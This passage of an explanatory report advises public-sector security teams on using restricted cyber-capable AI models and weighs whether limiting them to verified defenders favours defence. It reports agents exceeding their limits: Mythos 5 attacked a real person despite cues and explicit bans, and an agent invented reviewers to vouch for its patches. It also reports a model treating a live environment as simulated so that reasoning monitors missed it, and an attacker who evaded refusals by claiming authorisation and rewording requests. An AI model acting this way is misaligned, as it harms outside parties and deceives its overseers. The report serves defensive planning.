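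Opus 5.5 has a different weakness. When Anthropic tested it as an agent without the production safeguards, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison, although it also helped with legitimate security tasks most often. If an intruder steals a login to the team's account, the agency can't count on the model to refuse.

### Can a team just tell the model what is off limits?

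Clear instructions help, but they aren't reliable enough to replace technical limits. Opus 4.7 went ahead with the attack much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised it.

Mythos 5 was harder to stop. When a task exceeds the amount of text a model can handle, the software replaces the earlier history with a summary. Järviniemi and colleagues edited such a summary from the GitHub run, inserting as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. Mythos 5 still attacked in every sample. When they then added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in three of 25 samples. The ban greatly reduced the attacks, but a 12% failure rate is far too high for a system that holds people's medical and bank details.

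Asking the model to judge its own plan didn't work well either. Mythos 5 often carried on with an attack in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that the attack would harm a real person. Five of the six other models tested showed the same inconsistency, and the exception, Opus 5.5, may have recognised the test. A team that asks "Is this within your permission?" and gets a sensible answer still needs to check what the model does next.

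### What a security team can do

AISI, a government body that runs these models, paused its riskiest cyber evaluations after the July incident. It had resumed most of its work by 1 October, with help from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes tighter controls on internet access, monitoring during each run and a review of how the institute designs its tests. Later in October, AISI (2026) wrote that test environments must prevent harm "regardless of whether [the models] behave as expected".

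AISI also advises organisations in general to get the security basics right and be careful with outside code, and notes that the heads of the Five Eyes cyber agencies, including those of the United States, have jointly called for action in this area. But AISI drew its lessons for people who evaluate models, and a US agency's scans involve different systems and laws. Before its first scan, an agency should ask CISA and its own chief information officer which guidance on AI agents currently applies.

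The most important precaution for the benefits office is to test the model on an isolated copy of the portal and the records service, running on separate machines with invented claimants and blocking all outgoing traffic that the test doesn't need. Before the model starts, somebody should try to reach the internet and the live database from inside the copy. This check would probably have exposed the open connection in Anthropic's exercises. Red Team Access requires limits on outgoing traffic but Defense Access, the lower tier, doesn't, so a team with Defense Access has to add them on its own initiative.

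The office should create credentials that open only the test systems and expire when the work ends. It should also search the copied code for live passwords and replace any it finds. A model that goes outside its limits can do much less damage if the passwords it finds no longer work.

The instructions should list the systems in scope and rule out all others. They should tell the model that "no exploit found" is an acceptable result and give it a way to stop. Anthropic's test runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours. That is a long time to leave an agent alone with a difficult task, and dividing a big scan into shorter jobs would let a person review the plan before each one.

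The agency should log the model's commands, logins and network connections, and store the logs where the model can't change them. Automatic alerts should depend on those actions, not on the model's explanation of them. Anthropic found that its monitors that review a model's reasoning after a run would have missed the PyPI incident, because Mythos 5's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. Its newer monitors, which block actions during a run, caught such behaviour reliably, but an agency shouldn't assume that Bedrock in GovCloud includes them. Somebody at the agency should be able to end a run at once. AISI contained its incident within about an hour of noticing it, but general security monitoring didn't detect it until after the agent had contacted real people.

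A named employee should read and test every patch before it reaches a live system. The office can enforce this by denying the model's account permission to merge or install code. The reviewer should accept a colleague's approval only through the office's own login system, since the agent on GitHub invented people to vouch for its work. The office also needs a quick way to restore the previous version if a patch causes trouble.

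None of this prevents false assurances from the model. To test how reliable a clean report is, the office could plant a few known flaws in the copy and see how many the model finds. To check a patch, a tester should try other routes to the same data as well as the exploit the model reported.

Some flaws appear only in the live system, for example because its settings differ from the copy's. The model can propose a test for these flaws, and an employee can carry it out one step at a time, when the payment run isn't under way and there is a recent backup.

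An office with no test copy can still have the model read the code without running anything. The office would get more false alarms and have to confirm the findings by hand, so a small team may have to start with only the public parts of the portal.

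## Does limiting the models to verified defenders favour defence?

Restricted release probably helped the organisations that had Mythos in the spring. It does less for a public sector team that first got the model in GovCloud on 30 November, because by then anyone could download a Chinese model that was nearly as good as the first Mythos at building exploits. If recent trends hold, the team still has a five- or six-month lead over attackers who rely on such models.

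In August, Anthropic wrote that Project Glasswing had given defenders "a window of time" to fix flaws before similar models became generally available or reached malicious actors. This argument has four premises:

1. Defenders get the capability first.
2. Attackers have nothing as good in the meantime.
3. Defenders can use the interval to repair their systems.
4. Verification keeps the model itself away from attackers.

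The answers differ between defenders. A bank that joined in April and a county that joins in December are in very different positions.

### Who got the capability first?

The Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, a downloadable open-weight model, on 14 August. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai held the weights back for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. It spent the time on safety tests with vetted security partners, *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports. Defenders with access to Mythos had longer, depending on when they joined:

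| Group | First access to Mythos | Compared with the release of GLM-5.3's weights |
|---|---|---|
| First Glasswing partners | 7 April | Nearly five months before |
| CISA and the second group of partners | June | Two to three months before |
| Members of the expanded CVP | 6 October | More than five weeks after |
| GovCloud customers | 30 November | Three months after |

The first premise therefore holds for some large companies and a few federal bodies, but not for most of government. The White House originally wanted companies and agencies to fix as many flaws as possible before adversaries had similar tools, but it abruptly reversed course, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War to Itself*. One result was that parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in June in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White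 House imposes limits*.

In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, the security researcher Saxe complained that defenders were being denied the best closed model just as attackers were gaining open models that were nearly as good. This is a fair criticism of who got access rather than of restricting it, because a restricted release that had included state agencies in April would have given them the head start too. Anthropic replies that it first had to build safeguards that would let it admit more people safely.

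### How close are the open models?

In June, Anthropic expected comparable models to appear elsewhere within six to twelve months. Less than four months later, on 29 September, Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that such models "have now arrived". GLM-5.3 can build complete exploits on its own, and simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on.

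Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in showing that open models are dangerous. But other testers agree that GLM-5.3 is unusually capable for an open model, though most place it further behind the leading models than Anthropic does. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once in tests by the security firm Irregular. That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, but the leading closed models did better.

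Two research groups have estimated the gap in months. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Barry, gives Epoch AI's estimate from October. In Epoch's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) wrote on 23 October that GLM-5.3 scores about the same as the best closed models of six or seven months earlier. Those models would date from late March or April, when Mythos Preview came out.

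In July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that these models were four to seven months behind. For most of 2025, it had measured a gap of six to ten months. On 70 short tasks, such as reverse engineering a program, AISI found that GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, did about as well as Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On a simulated attack with 32 steps, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, also matched GLM-5.2 with Opus 4.6.

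AISI considers the second result weaker evidence, because it has few such simulations and can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it struggles to sustain a long task. It also warned that open models might not repeat the big jump that Mythos Preview made in April. GLM-5.3 nearly did so a few weeks later.

The gap may be smaller by now. On 3 December, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the newest leading open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind the closed frontier. But that figure is for general ability, and open models may lag further in cybersecurity.

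### What is left for a team that started on 30 November?

If open models trail by six to seven months, one should have matched Mythos Preview between early October and early November. A team that first used Mythos in GovCloud on 30 November would then have had no lead left in the capability that Anthropic originally restricted.

But the team got Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November. On the same estimate, an equally capable open model would arrive between early May and early June 2027, so the team would have a little over five or six months. On AISI's lower figure of four months, the open model could arrive in early March. The benefits office in the earlier example, which gets Mythos on 16 December, would then have less than three months.

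These dates are rough, since one unusually good open release could bring them forward. They also apply only to models the public can download. A foreign intelligence service may have a better model that no outsider has tested.

An attacker also doesn't need a model as capable as Mythos 5.2. If the missing permission check in the benefits portal is easy enough for GLM-5.3 to find, an attacker could have found it in September. The months until May matter for the harder flaws, which Mythos 5.2 can find and the open models can't. An office that starts with the easy flaws in its public systems fixes the ones attackers can already find.

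### Can defenders use the time?

The open-source figures show that repair is slow, so defenders with a five-month lead will fix far fewer flaws than they can find in that time. Five months may be just enough for an office to fix the serious problems in one or two systems.

Published fixes can also help attackers for a while, as Mythos's exploits for patched Windows flaws showed. Epoch AI's researchers tested this with Firefox in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026). They gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to users. The model worked out the flaws and built a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. Epoch AI reports that it succeeded against six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

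Users can't install an update until it is released, so the best remedy is for Mozilla and other developers to release fixes faster. An agency can only shorten the time it takes to install them. The experiment also matters for the decision to limit the models to verified defenders, because every flaw that Mythos helps to fix in open-source software may briefly become easier for everyone else to exploit.

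Before these models existed, attackers exploited only 5% to 6% of discovered vulnerabilities, according to Just Security. One reason is that building an exploit took an expert a lot of time. At $1,000 an exploit, the share may well rise.

Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) predicts that attackers will benefit more at first, because organisations have old systems and adopt new tools slowly. It also predicts that the advantage will start shifting back to defenders within one to two years, since they know their own networks and can use AI to patch and to detect intruders. If that is right, a few months' lead is useful but too short to protect a slow organisation until the advantage shifts back.

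### Does verification keep the model from attackers?

Verification keeps out casual attackers, but someone can still steal or misuse a verified team's access. Justin Beals, founder of the security firm Strike Graph, warned in June that organisations with powerful cyber models could become attractive targets, Techzine reported. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* says the company's own checks are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse" and work alongside other safeguards.

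Attackers have also broken into companies using models that needed no verification. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a young man in Addis Ababa who used Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies. He gave the models vague instructions and told them he was carrying out an authorised test. In more than 1,000 sessions, Opus raised nine policy flags and GPT-5.2 raised one. He got past them by rewording his requests.

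Uren concludes that keeping dangerous models from bad actors is "an unwinnable battle" and that governments should concentrate on securing systems. That focus is good advice, but the models failed because they had no way to check whether the man had permission, so the case also supports verification. A program that asks who its users are and what they may test gets at least some of that information.

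A bigger problem for the restriction is that the model is only part of what an attacker needs. When Booz Allen let 18 models attack a test network without supporting software, Mythos came first and Claude Sonnet 5 came 15th. Sonnet rivalled Mythos once the firm gave it an attack harness with tools and memory, which closed a 67-point gap, according to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*. Booz Allen had not tested open-weight or Chinese models with optimised harnesses, but if a good harness does as much for GLM-5.3, keeping Mythos away from attackers protects less than the rankings of models without harnesses suggest.

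Since Anthropic sells the same underlying model to everyone under the name Fable, the restriction now covers only the work that Fable's safeguards block. The restriction's value is roughly the difference between what Mythos can do on that work and what an attacker can do with an open model and a good harness.

### What were attackers doing in late 2026?

On 24 November, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) reports that the agency saw attackers combine automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to closed ones. The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not new in kind. On 5 December, the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure worldwide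 since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026).

The timing of the rise fits the release of GLM-5.3's weights at the end of August, but that doesn't prove the model caused it. Attackers' use of open models counts against the second premise, since those models are evidently good enough for them to work with. The resold access counts against the fourth premise, at least for closed models in general. Neither report shows that attackers have used Mythos.

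The centre also said that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen, so for the benefits office, prompt updates, phishing-resistant logins and working backups should come before any scan with Mythos. But the finding covers only attacks that somebody noticed. Mythos could help to prevent quiet break-ins through unknown flaws, which are the attacks least likely to appear in the centre's figures.

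Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued in early autumn that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had become downloadable in April. He expected more incidents, but as an acceleration rather than a sudden change. A rush of critical vulnerability disclosures followed, known as "Black October", which included flaws in GitLab. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), Lambert largely stands by his argument but admits that he is nervous about it and is not a cyber expert.

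So far, the evidence is closer to Lambert's acceleration than to a collapse, which weakens the more dramatic case for restriction. Restriction may still have kept the autumn from being worse, because the first Glasswing partners spent nearly five months fixing widely used software before GLM-5.3 came out.

### What do OpenAI and Google offer?

OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber is now part of Daybreak, its suite of security products. It has two tiers, Blue and Red. As of 30 November, OpenAI described them as follows, with Anthropic's lowest tier for comparison:

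| | Anthropic Defense Access | OpenAI Daybreak Blue | OpenAI Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Individuals over 18, companies, governments | Approved businesses; unclear for governments |
| Main work | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming flaws | Much the same, plus checking patches | Advanced authorised tests, controlled vulnerability research |
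| Newest general model with looser safeguards | Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol |
| Specialised cyber model | Mythos 5.2 | None | GPT-5.6 Cyber; GPT-6 Cyber needs separate approval |

For a team doing ordinary defensive work, Anthropic's offer is better on paper, because its lowest tier includes its best cyber model. OpenAI reserves its specialised models for Red, and its page lists no target review time.

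Governments apply to OpenAI through a separate form. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI To Extend Cyber Program to Government Agencies* reported the extension while Anthropic was in conflict with the administration. OpenAI's terms limit government access to approved users doing lawful, authorised defensive work. Customers normally have to cover OpenAI's costs if misuse of their access harms someone else, but the terms exempt government bodies that cannot legally make that promise, which will matter to many states.

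Like Anthropic, OpenAI doesn't include zero data retention by default. It doesn't let customers share their access with outsiders, though it has a separate partner programme for security products. Its help page lists only GPT-5.6-generation models for Daybreak on Amazon Bedrock and doesn't mention GovCloud. An agency that must stay on AWS may therefore get an older model from OpenAI than from Anthropic. However, OpenAI may be the only one of the two that a Navy team can use, because the Pentagon has excluded Anthropic.

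Google's terms are less clear. Booz Allen (2026) reports that Gemini 3.8 and xAI's Grok 4.7 refused attack requests where the firm had no privileged account or the developer offered none. An agency that wants looser safeguards on Gemini could ask Google whether it has a programme for this.

### Is finding vulnerabilities a US advantage?

In Anthropic's November announcement, Brad Medairy of Booz Allen called vulnerability discovery "a clear U.S. advantage over other global models" and cited his firm's research, the Cyber Weapon Index, which Booz Allen first published on 2 September. The index averages two scores, one for how well a model finds flaws in compiled programs without the source code and one for how far it gets in breaking into a network.

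In September, Mythos scored 74 for finding flaws, compared with 43 for Grok-4.5, 39 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 38 for China's Kimi K3. Kimi K3 beat the other six American models. Most of America's 36-point lead over China therefore came from Anthropic's model, and without Mythos the lead would have been five points.

The test also used only two programs, one with a planted flaw and one with a real, unpublished flaw. Nearly all the leading models found the planted flaw, so the ranking depended heavily on the real one. Booz Allen's account of the real flaw is confusing, as The Next Web noticed. Booz Allen says both that all nine frontier models tested scored zero and that Anthropic's models identified the flaw.

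The October update covers 30 models and again finds a clear US advantage "in these tests", a qualification that Medairy left out. It also shows Chinese models catching up at attacks. The best Chinese score for breaking into a network rose from 47 to 70, while the best American score was 86.

Booz Allen sells cybersecurity services to the government and announced a defence product, Vellox Labs Guile, together with the index. This commercial interest doesn't make the results wrong, and CyberScoop noted that independent experts shared the main conclusions of an earlier Booz Allen report. A US lead of some months is plausible, though the estimates from Epoch and AISI are better evidence for it than the index. Medairy's advice to let agencies use the models doesn't depend on the lead, since a small lead would give agencies even more reason to hurry.

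### Who is left out?

A small town can apply for Defense Access through an ordinary account, without GovCloud. But a town with one IT employee has nobody to check what Mythos finds, and it has little code to scan because vendors own most of its software. It gains more if its vendors use Mythos on their products or if a contractor does the work as a managed service.

Z.ai used this problem to argue against Anthropic's approach. Baptista and Chen reported that when the company launched GLM-5.3, it said smaller security teams should have advanced tools too. Open models are cheaper. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid about $6 a task for GLM-5.2 and $15 for Opus 4.6. An organisation can also run open models on its own machines, without sending its code to an outside provider. But somebody still has to set up the model and check the results, and Irregular found that GLM-5.3 repeatedly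 ignored instructions. Some governments' rules may also forbid Chinese models.

The main subsidy that Anthropic announced in August is $35 million in credits for organisations that secure open-source software. None of it is set aside for local governments, though they benefit when someone fixes software they use. For years, CISA has scanned the internet-facing systems of state and local governments for free, and a town could ask whether it still does. Such scans look for known problems, and the British findings suggest that a small office should start with those.

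Allied governments can't use the GovCloud offer, which is for US public bodies, but some have had access by other routes. Project Glasswing's second group included NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, according to a Financial Times report that Techzine cites. It is unclear how Anthropic would treat a foreign ministry that applied to the ordinary programme. Even an ally with access depends on the US government, whose export-control order in June interrupted the supply of Mythos 5.
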